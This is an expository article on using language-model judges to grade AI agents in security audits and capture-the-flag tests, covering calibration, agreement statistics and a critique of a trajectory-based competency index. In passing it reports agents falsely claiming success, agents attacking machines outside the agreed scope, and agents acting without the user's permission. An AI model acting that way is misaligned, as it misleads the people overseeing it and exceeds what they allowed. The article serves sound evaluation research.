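# Language-model judges in security audits and competency evaluations: calibration, gaming and the value of the scores as evidence

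## What a language-model judge does in a security evaluation

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that uses a fixed prompt and a scoring rule to grade another system's output. Evaluators took up the method in 2023 to compare chat assistants. They now also use it in security work, where the judge may grade a report on software flaws, the record of a simulated break-in by an AI agent, or a model's reply to someone trying to extract forbidden material. Some writers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and the judge an "autograder".

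A language-model judge accepts some work that fails and rejects some that succeeds, so the share of items it accepts can differ from the share that deserved acceptance. Yet Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluators typically publish the accepted share without correcting it or stating its uncertainty.

### What code can check and what it cannot

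In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contestant attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or server to extract a secret string, called the flag. A line of code can grade the attempt by comparing the submitted string with the correct one. This kind of code, called a programmatic grader, works wherever success produces a definite result that code can check, such as a flag, a passing test or a changed account balance. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of programmatic graders. Their main weakness is that they can reject a valid solution that does not fit the expected pattern.

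Penetration tests are harder to grade. A client hires people to attack its systems within agreed limits and report how they got in. Code can check whether the attackers gained administrator rights, but Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) argue in *PentestJudge* that a professional must also stay within the agreed scope and avoid knocking out services. They warn that an agent graded only on end results could learn to imitate a tool that fires known exploits at a target in bulk. Such an agent would pass the check but be unfit for a company's live network.

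Audit reports are written in prose, and two auditors who have found the same flaw may describe it in different words and point to different lines of code. A text comparison would miss the match, so EVMbench, a benchmark of smart-contract security, uses a judge to read both descriptions and decide whether they concern the same flaw. Free-text findings from any detector (a tool or model that reports suspected vulnerabilities or attacks) need to be compared in the same way.

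Human experts could do all this reading, but it would be expensive. The penetration tests that Caldwell and colleagues graded averaged 138 tool calls, and a single call can be a network scan with pages of output. They calculated that one of the cheaper judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded a run for 82 cents, about 115 times less than an expert paid $120 an hour. RAND, the American research institute, describes the same problem in a report on autograders, which says that evaluators of open-ended tasks have had to choose between naive automatic metrics and costly human grading.

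An evaluation can combine an LLM judge with code-based checks. In Anthropic's example, an agent must repair a login system that accepts empty passwords. Tests check that the system rejects them, another check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log, a static analyser scans the new code, and the LLM judge grades only the code's quality. This division is sensible because the judge cannot introduce errors on questions that code settles.

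### From chatbots to security agents

The use of language models as judges grew out of chatbot evaluation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, in picking the better of two answers to open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%.

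*FairJudge* (2026) describes how researchers went on to train models specifically for judging and to write explicit rubrics into the judge's instructions. *BabelJudge* (2026), a study of how reliable judges are across languages and tasks, reports that evaluators increasingly ask judges to grade the whole course of an agent's work. This changes what makes a judgment correct. In 2023 the judge had to predict which answer people would prefer, and its judgment was correct if it matched their preference. But whether an agent attacked a machine outside its scope is a question of fact, and a judge can get it wrong even when its explanation sounds reasonable.

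The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published best practices in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends using language-model judges with detailed rubrics when a program cannot verify the answers, and validating the judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It formally excludes tests of agents and adversarial tests of safeguards, which together cover much of security evaluation, but the Network says its practices also apply to many agent tests.

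### The parts of a judged evaluation

Every judged evaluation starts from a set of items. An item may be a complete run by an agent, one finding in an audit report or, in the scheme of Caldwell and colleagues, one requirement applied to one run. The choice of item affects what the final percentage means. Caldwell and colleagues took their verdicts from three runs, so however many requirements they checked, their verdicts cover only three attempts at the break-in.

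For each item, the judge receives evidence. For agents, this is usually the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can claim at the end of a run that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and it can also claim to have taken over a server when it hasn't.

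Evaluators differ in how much of the trajectory they show the judge. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, the judge gets the complete history of actions and every screenshot, up to 100 of them. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, condense the trajectory into a summary before grading it. Caldwell and colleagues, whose records were too long for some of their judge models to take in at once, gave the judge search tools instead. This worked badly for some openly available models. When checking a requirement that put a certain user account off limits, they often read only a handful of the agent's actions, didn't see the account and passed the agent, leaving more than a hundred actions unread. A judge that sees the entire record can still grade it wrongly. *BabelJudge* lists blind spots to test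 for, among them a preference for longer trajectories and a failure to notice wrong values in a tool call, which in a penetration test can include the address of a machine that the agent had no permission to touch.

The rubric is the set of written criteria that the judge applies. Vague criteria produce inconsistent grades. Anthropic proposes that a task is clear enough if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

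Some evaluators give the judge a reference answer, a known good solution to compare against. Shao and colleagues give theirs an expert's write-up of how to solve each capture-the-flag challenge. Zheng and colleagues made the case for this earlier, when they found that GPT-4 called incorrect answers to mathematics questions correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading cut the failures to 6. The failures fell to 3 when it solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers under review, and was then given its own solution as a reference. The model could do the mathematics, but seeing the wrong answers had misled it.

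Giving the judge an expert's reference solution has a drawback in security, where there is often more than one way to break into a system. The judge may conclude that an agent went wrong when it reached the flag by a route the expert never considered. Judging without a reference avoids this, but the verdict then depends on the judge model's own knowledge of security.

The judge's verdict may be a yes or no, or a rating on a scale. Ratings can record partial success, but they leave the judge more room to be generous. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values agents show in their behavior, scores each criterion from 0 to 2. Three psychologists, who did not know the judge's scores, graded 100 trajectories with the same rubric. The judge and the humans agreed exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, and in the most common disagreement the humans gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Errors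 can therefore lean in one direction even when agreement is high.

The last step is aggregation, which combines many verdicts into one score. *MyPCBench* uses the same verdicts to report both a weighted average of the criteria met and the share of tasks in which the agent met all of them. If a penetration test has ten equally weighted requirements and the agent violates only the one on scope, its average is 90%, but the run fails under the stricter rule that every requirement must be met. A client whose payroll server went down as a result would probably prefer the stricter rule.

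### Counting a judge's errors

Evaluators measure how often a judge errs by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are the verdicts human experts reach after resolving their disagreements. Evaluators treat these labels as the truth by convention, which is safer in some fields than in others. Caldwell and colleagues report that similarly skilled penetration testers did not disagree when they graded the same trajectory, whereas the humans in the chatbot study differed on about one comparison in five.

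Suppose experts have labelled 100 items and found 40 successes and 60 failures. The prevalence, or true share of successes, is 40%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning it accepts 90% of the true successes, and a specificity of 0.7, meaning it rejects 70% of the true failures. Lee and colleagues use the same two rates in their running example.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
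| True successes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| True failures | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The judge accepts 36 items correctly and 18 wrongly. Its raw score, the share of items it accepts, is therefore 54%, against a true share of 40%. Accepting a failure is over-credit, and its rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 30%. Rejecting a success is under-credit, at a rate of 1 minus the sensitivity, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted items that are true successes: 36 out of 54, or 67%. Someone who picks an item from the judge's list of successes has one chance in three of picking a failure. (Many papers call sensitivity "recall" and combine it with precision into a single figure, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean and comes to 0.77 here.)

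In general the expected raw score follows from three quantities:

raw score = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. An evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can solve the same equation to recover the 40% from the 0.54.

The size of the distortion depends on the prevalence as much as on the judge. On a harder set, with 10 successes in 100 attempts, the same judge accepts 9 of the successes and 27 of the 90 failures. The raw score is then 36%, more than three times the true rate, and precision drops to 25%. At a prevalence of 75% the two kinds of error cancel and the raw score is correct; above that it is too low. So a judge that distorts the results only slightly on easy exercises can badly inflate them on difficult ones, where there are more failed attempts to accept by mistake.

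### Agreement beyond chance

Many papers report none of these rates and give only the share of items on which judge and experts agree. In the table that is 36 plus 42, or 78%. The figure sounds respectable, but two raters who handed out verdicts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

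Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts an item. The judge accepts 54% of items and the experts accept 40%, so by chance both would accept 0.54 × 0.40 of the items and both would reject 0.46 × 0.60, which makes p_e 0.492. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.492) / (1 − 0.492), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

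Correcting for chance also makes the 2023 result less impressive. Zheng and colleagues give 50% as the agreement between two random judges when ties are excluded, so the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans becomes 0.70. When ties count as a third verdict, GPT-4 and humans agree in 66% of cases, against 33% by chance, or roughly 0.49 after correction. Humans agree with each other slightly less on both measures.

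Kappa has two limits that matter for security scores. It changes with the prevalence of successes. On the harder set, which has 10 successes, the same judge with the same error rates has a kappa of 0.28. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. A second judge that wrongly accepted 4 of the 60 failures and wrongly rejected 18 of the 40 successes would have a kappa of 0.51, close to the first judge's 0.57, but it would report a success rate of 26% where the first reports 54%.

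Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table, it is 0.56. Evaluators use alpha when they have more than two raters or when some raters have skipped items. They also use it for ratings, because it can count a 1 against a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 2. Kappa and alpha both measure agreement without taking either the judge or the expert as correct. If the judge and the expert share a misconception about, say, what counts as exploiting a vulnerability, both statistics will be high.

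## What it means for a judge to be calibrated

Researchers use "calibration" in three senses when they write about judges. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, mean that a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Lee and colleagues use a "calibration dataset" of expert-labelled items to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, use the word to describe a difference in marks, where one of their judges scores the same work higher than the other. A judge can have any one of these properties without the other two, so a reader who learns only that a judge is calibrated can't know what its scores are worth.

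### Confidence calibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Evaluators can measure this confidence by asking the judge to state it as a number, by asking the same question ten times and counting how often each verdict comes up, or by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer.

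The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

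Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts. It states 90% confidence in ten of them, and nine are right. It states 60% in the other ten, and four are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.185. Lower is better on both. Another judge also gets 13 of 20 right but states 65% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, although its confidence doesn't help a human choose which verdicts to recheck. Its Brier score is worse, at about 0.23. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about constant predictions in general, and it is a good reason to distrust an ECE reported without a Brier score.

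Published measurements mostly show that language-model judges are overconfident. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. When the models stated their own confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, which was right on 77% of the pairs, to 74.2 points for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20%. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs, but its confidence clustered between 90% and 100%, and its ECE was 39 points. Asking it ten times and counting votes raised the ECE to 47 points because it tended to repeat its wrong answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the pairs are hard by design, so a current judge with a clear rubric may do much better.

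Stronger models can still overestimate their chances of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (about 10%). The model was predicting its own success, not grading another system. Its estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing which conjectures to try, because a settled conjecture had a higher estimate than an unsettled one in about 71% of comparisons.

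Calibration also depends on what the judge is grading. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an example in which a judge assigns answers a 25% or a 75% probability of being correct, equally often. On one task those probabilities are accurate. On another they are reversed, so 75% of the answers it marked at 25% are correct. The judge's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5, even though half the answers are correct on each task and it assigns the same probabilities equally often. Unlabelled data from the second task would not reveal the change, however much was collected.

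Their experiments, in which 13 judges graded small models' answers on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to code, support this. The eight main judges, all small open models, had an average Brier score of 0.41, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23. The researchers then adjusted the main judges' probabilities with Platt scaling, a standard two-parameter correction. When fitted on one task and applied to another, it worsened the Brier score in 34% of cases. Fitting it on just 16 labelled items from the new task reduced that to 12%.

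A judge with perfectly calibrated confidence can still misreport the success rate. For example, a judge might grade 100 runs, 40 of them successful, with 80% confidence in every verdict and get 80 right, so its confidence is calibrated. It would report a success rate of 60% if its 20 errors were all wrong acceptances, but 20% if they were all wrong rejections. Its confidence also doesn't measure how good a run was, since it can be 80% confident in its verdicts on both a clumsy break-in and an expert one.

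A judge that instead gives a calibrated probability that each run succeeded would avoid the first problem. The average of those probabilities equals the true share of successes, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the gap between the average and the true share is never larger than the calibration error. But the probabilities have to be calibrated on the runs in question, which again requires labels.

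### Error-rate calibration

A judge has error-rate calibration when the evaluator knows its sensitivity and specificity for the items it is scoring. The judge doesn't have to be accurate. The judge in the earlier table is right on 78 items in 100. If it stated 99% confidence every time, its ECE would be 0.21, and it has no scale to compare with an expert's because it only answers yes or no. The evaluator can still use its raw score by correcting for the two known error rates.

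*trajectory-judge* (2026) reports sensitivity and specificity for several judges that look for faults in agents' trajectories. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks runs step by step, gave the same confidence, 0.90, in 89% of cases. Although its error rates are useful, its confidence does little to show which of its verdicts are more likely to be right.

It is hard to ensure that a judge is calibrated for the items it is scoring, because error rates measured on some agents may not hold for others. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. When the judge's error rates are estimated on all agents but one and used to correct the success rate of the agent left out, the corrected rate is off by between −18.6 and +9.7 percentage points. This can happen even if the judge doesn't know which agent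 it is grading, because agents differ in how long their trajectories are, how many tools they call and how they fail, and the judge's errors vary with all of these.

A judge's error rate can depend heavily on the kind of failure it has to detect. In the *trajectory-judge* tests, a judge of outcomes caught 34% of the runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool, while the step-by-step judges caught all of them. A set of hand-written rules caught none of those runs but caught every run in which the agent had made up an argument in a tool call, so the rules' overall error rate depends on the mix of faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, gives a similar example from medicine. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, and 0.24 when it checked altered ones. Error rates from penetration tests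 where agents failed to get in may be a poor guide to tests where they got in by leaving the agreed scope.

### Scale calibration

Some judges give ratings instead of verdicts. For them, scale calibration means that a rating of 0.8 from the judge means the same as a 0.8 from an expert. Evaluators test this with the average difference between the judge's and the expert's ratings, which shows whether the judge is harsh or lenient, and the mean absolute error, which shows how far it misses on a typical item. These measures can differ widely. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual writing and translation, a panel of three judges had a mean absolute error of 0.69, but its ratings averaged only 0.21 points below those of humans because most of the errors cancelled out.

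A well-scaled judge can still have unknown error rates. Suppose experts pass a penetration-test run at 0.70 or above, and the judge's ratings always fall within 0.05 of theirs. The ratings are interchangeable for most purposes, but if most runs lie between 0.66 and 0.74, the judge can wrongly pass or fail a large share of them. The evaluator won't know how many without comparing the judge's decisions with the experts'. The judge might also claim to be certain of every rating. *BenGER* (2026), which grades legal reasoning in German law, reports kappa at the pass mark as well as correlation and mean absolute error, because a high correlation over the whole scale doesn't guarantee agreement on who passes.

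### Consistency

A judge is consistent if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, but it can be consistently wrong. For example, a judge that passes a run because the agent's closing message claims administrator rights will probably pass the same run again.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two questions with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates how able a pupil is and how hard the exam questions are at the same time. In this adaptation, each piece of work has a hidden quality θ, and each wording of the judge's prompt has its own way of turning quality into marks:

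P(mark of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The parameter β_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of getting a mark of k or higher, and α is how sharply the marks respond to quality. Seven models served as judges, each with an original prompt and three trivial variations of it (typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms).

The first check is for consistency and uses no human marks. A judge passes if the spread of quality within each mark varies by no more than about 10% across the wordings, and if at least 70% of the variance in the estimated qualities reflects real differences rather than estimation error. The second check, made only after the first, compares the judge's estimates with those from human marks. It tests whether the judge's best- and worst-marked items lie as far apart in quality as the humans' do, and measures how far the two distributions differ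 overall.

GPT-4o's results show why the order matters. When it rated the "consistency" of summaries (a criterion for the summaries, not a property of the judge), it easily passed both parts of the first check, with a variation of 5% and a reliability of 0.91. But the gap in estimated quality between its best- and worst-marked summaries was 1.89 times the gap for the humans. An evaluator who stopped after the first check would have thought the judge was sound.

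Choi and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which judges differ from humans. When judges rated the coherence of summaries, the estimated quality rose with the human marks but at a different rate, which an evaluator could in principle correct by rescaling. When they rated the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human marks rose, and the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. Yet the reliability figures for those image judges were around 0.9. Rescaling can't correct their scores, because they were measuring something precisely, but not what the humans were rating.

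Agreement between several judges has the same weakness. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models and three human examiners marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with one another far more than the humans did (average weighted kappa of 0.71 against 0.47). Nearly all of the gap came from three answers on a point that the regulations don't settle. The experts had reason to disagree about those answers, so the models' higher agreement is little evidence that they understood the law better.

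Oh and colleagues provide a case closer to security. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, simulates agents that act before the user asks, and it partly measures whether they seek approval when the user wants them to. Two judges rated how far a user would trust each agent, and their ratings correlated at 0.89, but both were fairly tolerant of agents that overstepped. Claude Opus 5 got 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence but chose the degree of autonomy the user wanted in only 52% of tasks. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, even though the work was correct. Acting without permission is one of the worst things a penetration tester can do, so even when two judges agree about a run, someone may still need to check whether they were too lenient about unauthorized actions.

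### Agreement when successes are rare

Agreement with experts can mislead too, especially on hard exercises. Imagine 100 attempts of which 5 succeed, and a judge that fails every one. It agrees with the experts on 95% of items. Chance agreement is also 95%, because a judge that never accepts anything will match the experts on all 95 failures, so kappa is 0. Compare a judge that finds 4 of the 5 successes and wrongly accepts 4 failures:

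| | Fails everything | Finds 4 of 5 successes, wrongly accepts 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Raw score (true share 5%) | 0% | 8% |

Kappa gives the right result in this case. In others it seems too low for the level of agreement, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Almost all the ratings fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was high, and the mismatches were enough to push kappa below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns of the same effect in safety evaluations, where one label often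 dominates, and reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

Some researchers switch to other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with PABAK and Gwet's AC1 for its deliberately lopsided validation sets. For yes-or-no verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, while AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. These statistics are reasonable for showing that annotators rarely disagree, but using them to pick a security judge would be a mistake. In the table, PABAK doesn't distinguish the useless judge from the useful one, and AC1 scores the useless one slightly higher.

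Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does separate them. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for it because kappa measures how consistently two raters label items, while someone choosing a judge wants to know how often it is right. Balanced accuracy also doesn't change with prevalence as long as the two error rates stay the same. But it hides which of the two rates is the weak one. The second judge has good balanced accuracy and still overstates the success rate by more than half, so evaluators should publish both rates.

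Real judges can also agree more often but have a lower kappa when one verdict is rare. In Proactivity-Gym, by Oh and colleagues, two judges decided whether an agent had correctly put off the less urgent of two tasks while starting on the urgent one. Few agents had, and the judges agreed in 89.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. On the easier question of whether the agent had started the urgent task, they agreed in only 73.3% of cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.49.

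### Same ranking, different scores

The two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, graded the same 2,070 trajectories. Their marks for whether the work was correct and well grounded correlated at 0.92, but Qwen's marks averaged 0.43 and Gemini's averaged 0.60. The mean absolute difference between their marks was 0.17, the same as the difference between the averages, which implies that Gemini almost never gave the lower mark.

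Oh and colleagues then averaged the scores for each configuration, meaning a model together with the software that runs it and its reasoning setting. The two judges ranked the configurations by capability almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.999. That figure somewhat overstates the judges' agreement. The capability score includes checks by a program, which give the same result whichever judge grades the rest, and the main configurations ranged from 14 to 67 points out of 100, which made many of the comparisons easy. Still, Oh and colleagues seem right to conclude that the choice of judge affected the absolute scores much more than the order.

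Correlation can't reveal a constant difference of this kind. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a judge that marks 0.3 points too low throughout and has a correlation of 0.95 with humans but a kappa of 0.45. Evaluators can test absolute agreement on ratings with an intraclass correlation, but it comes in several versions, and a constant offset doesn't change the one for consistency. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, reports using the version for absolute agreement but prints the formula for consistency.

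*M-GATE* argues that its judges' harshness doesn't matter for rankings because the same panel scores every model. This holds if the panel is equally harsh on every model, but it may not be. In the web-agent results in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the errors differed by up to 28 points between agents, which is enough to reverse the order of two agents of similar ability.

### Calibration within groups

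We can require a judge to be calibrated within groups of items as well as overall. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 audit reports a 70% chance of being correct, and 70 are. If 30 of the 50 long reports and 40 of the 50 short ones are correct, the judge is calibrated overall, but its scores are 10 points too high for long reports and 10 points too low for short ones.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known biases of judges as calibration errors in particular groups. These biases include preferences for long answers, for the answer shown first and for answers from the judge's own model family. For each group and each band of confidence, the paper's method, CaLLM, compares the judge's average confidence with how often humans preferred the answer. It then tries to keep the difference small in all groups at once, a goal known as multicalibration. Without changing the judge, CaLLM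 learns a correction from human-labelled examples, using the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the two answers.

In tests on five sets of paired answers, with an open model from Meta as the judge, CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best rival methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. CaLLM achieved these results without information about the groups, and providing that information reduced the errors further.

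These results would be harder to get in a security evaluation. CaLLM did best on the largest datasets, one with 73,900 comparisons. On the smallest, with 709, the position error was still about 13%. The guarantee is weaker for rarer groups and fails for any bias that does not show up in the numerical representation. The method also handles only choices between two answers and treats human preference as the truth. Expert-labelled penetration tests are much scarcer than these comparisons, so evaluators may have to name a few groups in advance, such as agents or types of vulnerability, and check the judge on each.

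### Which claims need which calibration

An evaluator can claim that one agent is better than another without any of the three kinds of calibration, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both agents and add up to more than 1, the agent with the higher true success rate also has the higher expected raw score. The expected gap between the raw scores is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With rates of 0.9 and 0.7, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6, so the evaluator needs more runs to tell it from noise. A high rank correlation between the judge and experts is good evidence for such a claim, provided that it comes from agents about as close in ability as the ones being compared.

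To support a claim about an absolute level, such as "the agent completes 40% of the exercises", an evaluator needs either error-rate calibration, to correct the raw score, or calibrated probabilities of success. A claim about an average rating requires scale calibration, and no correlation can replace it. For example, Qwen and Gemini gave the same work average ratings of 0.43 and 0.60, which can't both be correct.

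Thresholds require the closest calibration. If a policy required an average score of 0.5, the same set of trajectories would fail with one of those judges and pass with the other. When the pass mark applies to single runs, the judge's scale has to match the experts' near that mark, and the evaluator needs to know the error rates there. When an evaluator automatically accepts verdicts above, say, 90% confidence and sends the rest to a human, what matters is confidence calibration around 90%.

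Better calibration on average doesn't guarantee better decisions at a threshold. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted answers with a probability of at least 50% and set the rest aside at a fixed penalty. They applied a correction fitted on other tasks. This kind of correction had improved the average Brier score, but here it moved many probabilities below 50%. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

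## A competency index built from agent trajectories

An agent scores zero on a flag check whether it stopped one step short of the flag or never understood the program it was attacking. Shao and colleagues built CTFJudge to tell such runs apart. It rates an agent's trajectory on six skills and averages the ratings into the CTF Competency Index (CCI), which runs from 0 to 1.

### From log to index

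CTFJudge works in three stages, each with its own prompt to a language model. The model first summarizes an expert's write-up of the challenge as numbered steps, with the key actions and commands in each, and then summarizes the agent's log in the same way. The agents in the study ran on D-CIPHER, a framework in which a planner model assigns tasks to executor models, so the prompt for the second stage covers planning and delegation as well as commands and findings. Any mistake in a summary carries over into the ratings.

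In the last stage, the judge compares the two summaries and rates the six factors. It also writes a commentary and, if the agent failed, chooses the reasons from a list of 21. Shao and colleagues describe the judge as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little random variation in its output, but in their appendix they describe it as the older Claude 3 Sonnet.

The index is a weighted sum:

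CCI(T, G) = Σ w_i × F_i(T, G), where Σ w_i = 1

Here T is the summary of the agent's trajectory, G is the summary of the expert's solution, F_i is the rating on factor i and w_i is that factor's weight. Shao and colleagues gave each factor a weight of one sixth, on the grounds that finding a flag requires competence in every one of these activities. Suppose the judge rates a run as follows:

| Factor | What it covers | Example rating |
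|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability understanding | Identifying and interpreting the flaw | 0.90 |
| Reconnaissance thoroughness | Depth of information gathering | 0.85 |
| Exploitation methodology | Soundness of the planned attack | 0.60 |
| Technical accuracy | Correct execution of commands | 0.70 |
| Efficiency of approach | Economy of time and resources | 0.40 |
| Adaptability | Handling of unexpected results | 0.50 |

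The six ratings add up to 3.95, so the index, which is their average, is 0.66. This agent understood the flaw and scouted well but attacked clumsily. The index alone doesn't show that, because six ratings of 0.66 would give the same index.

The judge scored three runs in the appendix as follows. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet escaped from a restricted Python environment by much the same route as the expert and got 1.0 on every factor. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash faced a program that encoded a knight's tour of a chessboard, never went beyond basic inspection commands and got 0.0 on every factor. An agent running DeepSeek V3 had to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and scan it. It drew the code but couldn't get any scanning software to work, so it never read the flag. It got 0.75 on every factor, although a flag check would have given it the same score as the Gemini agent, which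 made no progress.

### Results from 2025

Shao and colleagues tested the index on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges selected from the larger NYU CTF Bench. They estimated each challenge's difficulty by counting how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved it. The set covers categories unevenly, with 16 challenges in reverse engineering and 12 in cryptography but only three in web security and two in forensics. Seven models tried each challenge.

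| Model | Solved, out of 50 | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 40% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 8% |

Claude 4 Sonnet also had the best ratings, between 77.5 and 84.5 out of 100 on the six factors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average index than Flash, especially in exploitation and adaptability, even though it solved eight fewer challenges. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that Pro reasoned in a more structured way and Flash was less systematic.

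The solve counts are uncertain because the main text and appendix disagree. The main text reports 38 solves for Claude 4 Sonnet, but the appendix's success rates by category at the default settings work out to 33 solves in two tables and 28 in a third. The third table does give 38 solves at a different output-length limit, with exactly the same breakdown by category as the main text, so the cause may be a labelling error. Or the researchers may have run the default settings more than once and got different results.

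The ranking is now out of date. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on CTFTiny with the same framework. The median model recovered the flag in 86% of its runs, more than the best model did in 2025. But the case for the index doesn't depend on which models were tested, and it applies to any score a judge builds from an agent's log.

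### The argument for the index

Shao and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Successful runs have high, even ratings, while failed runs have lower ratings with sharp dips.
2. The index therefore measures competence.
3. When the index and the solve count disagree, as they do for Pro and Flash, the index reveals a quality of reasoning that the solve count misses.

The evidence for the index comes from cases where it agrees with the flag check, but its value lies in the cases where they disagree, because the flag check would be enough if they always agreed. Someone with security expertise would have to read the disputed runs to find out whether the index is right about them, and neither the main text nor the appendices report that anyone did.

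### Could the judge see the outcome?

The judge was almost certainly shown which runs had succeeded, so the gap between its ratings of successful and failed runs is weaker evidence than blind ratings would have provided. The prompt for summarising the agent's log includes an instruction to cover "flag discovery", and the judge's prompt includes a question about why the agent failed, if it did. A judge prompted to explain a failure may well give lower ratings to match.

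The ratings contain some evidence that the judge did not simply copy each run's outcome into every factor, which would have lowered all six in the failed runs. Scores for reconnaissance and vulnerability understanding barely differed between successful and failed runs, whereas scores for exploitation, efficiency and adaptability were much lower in the failed runs.

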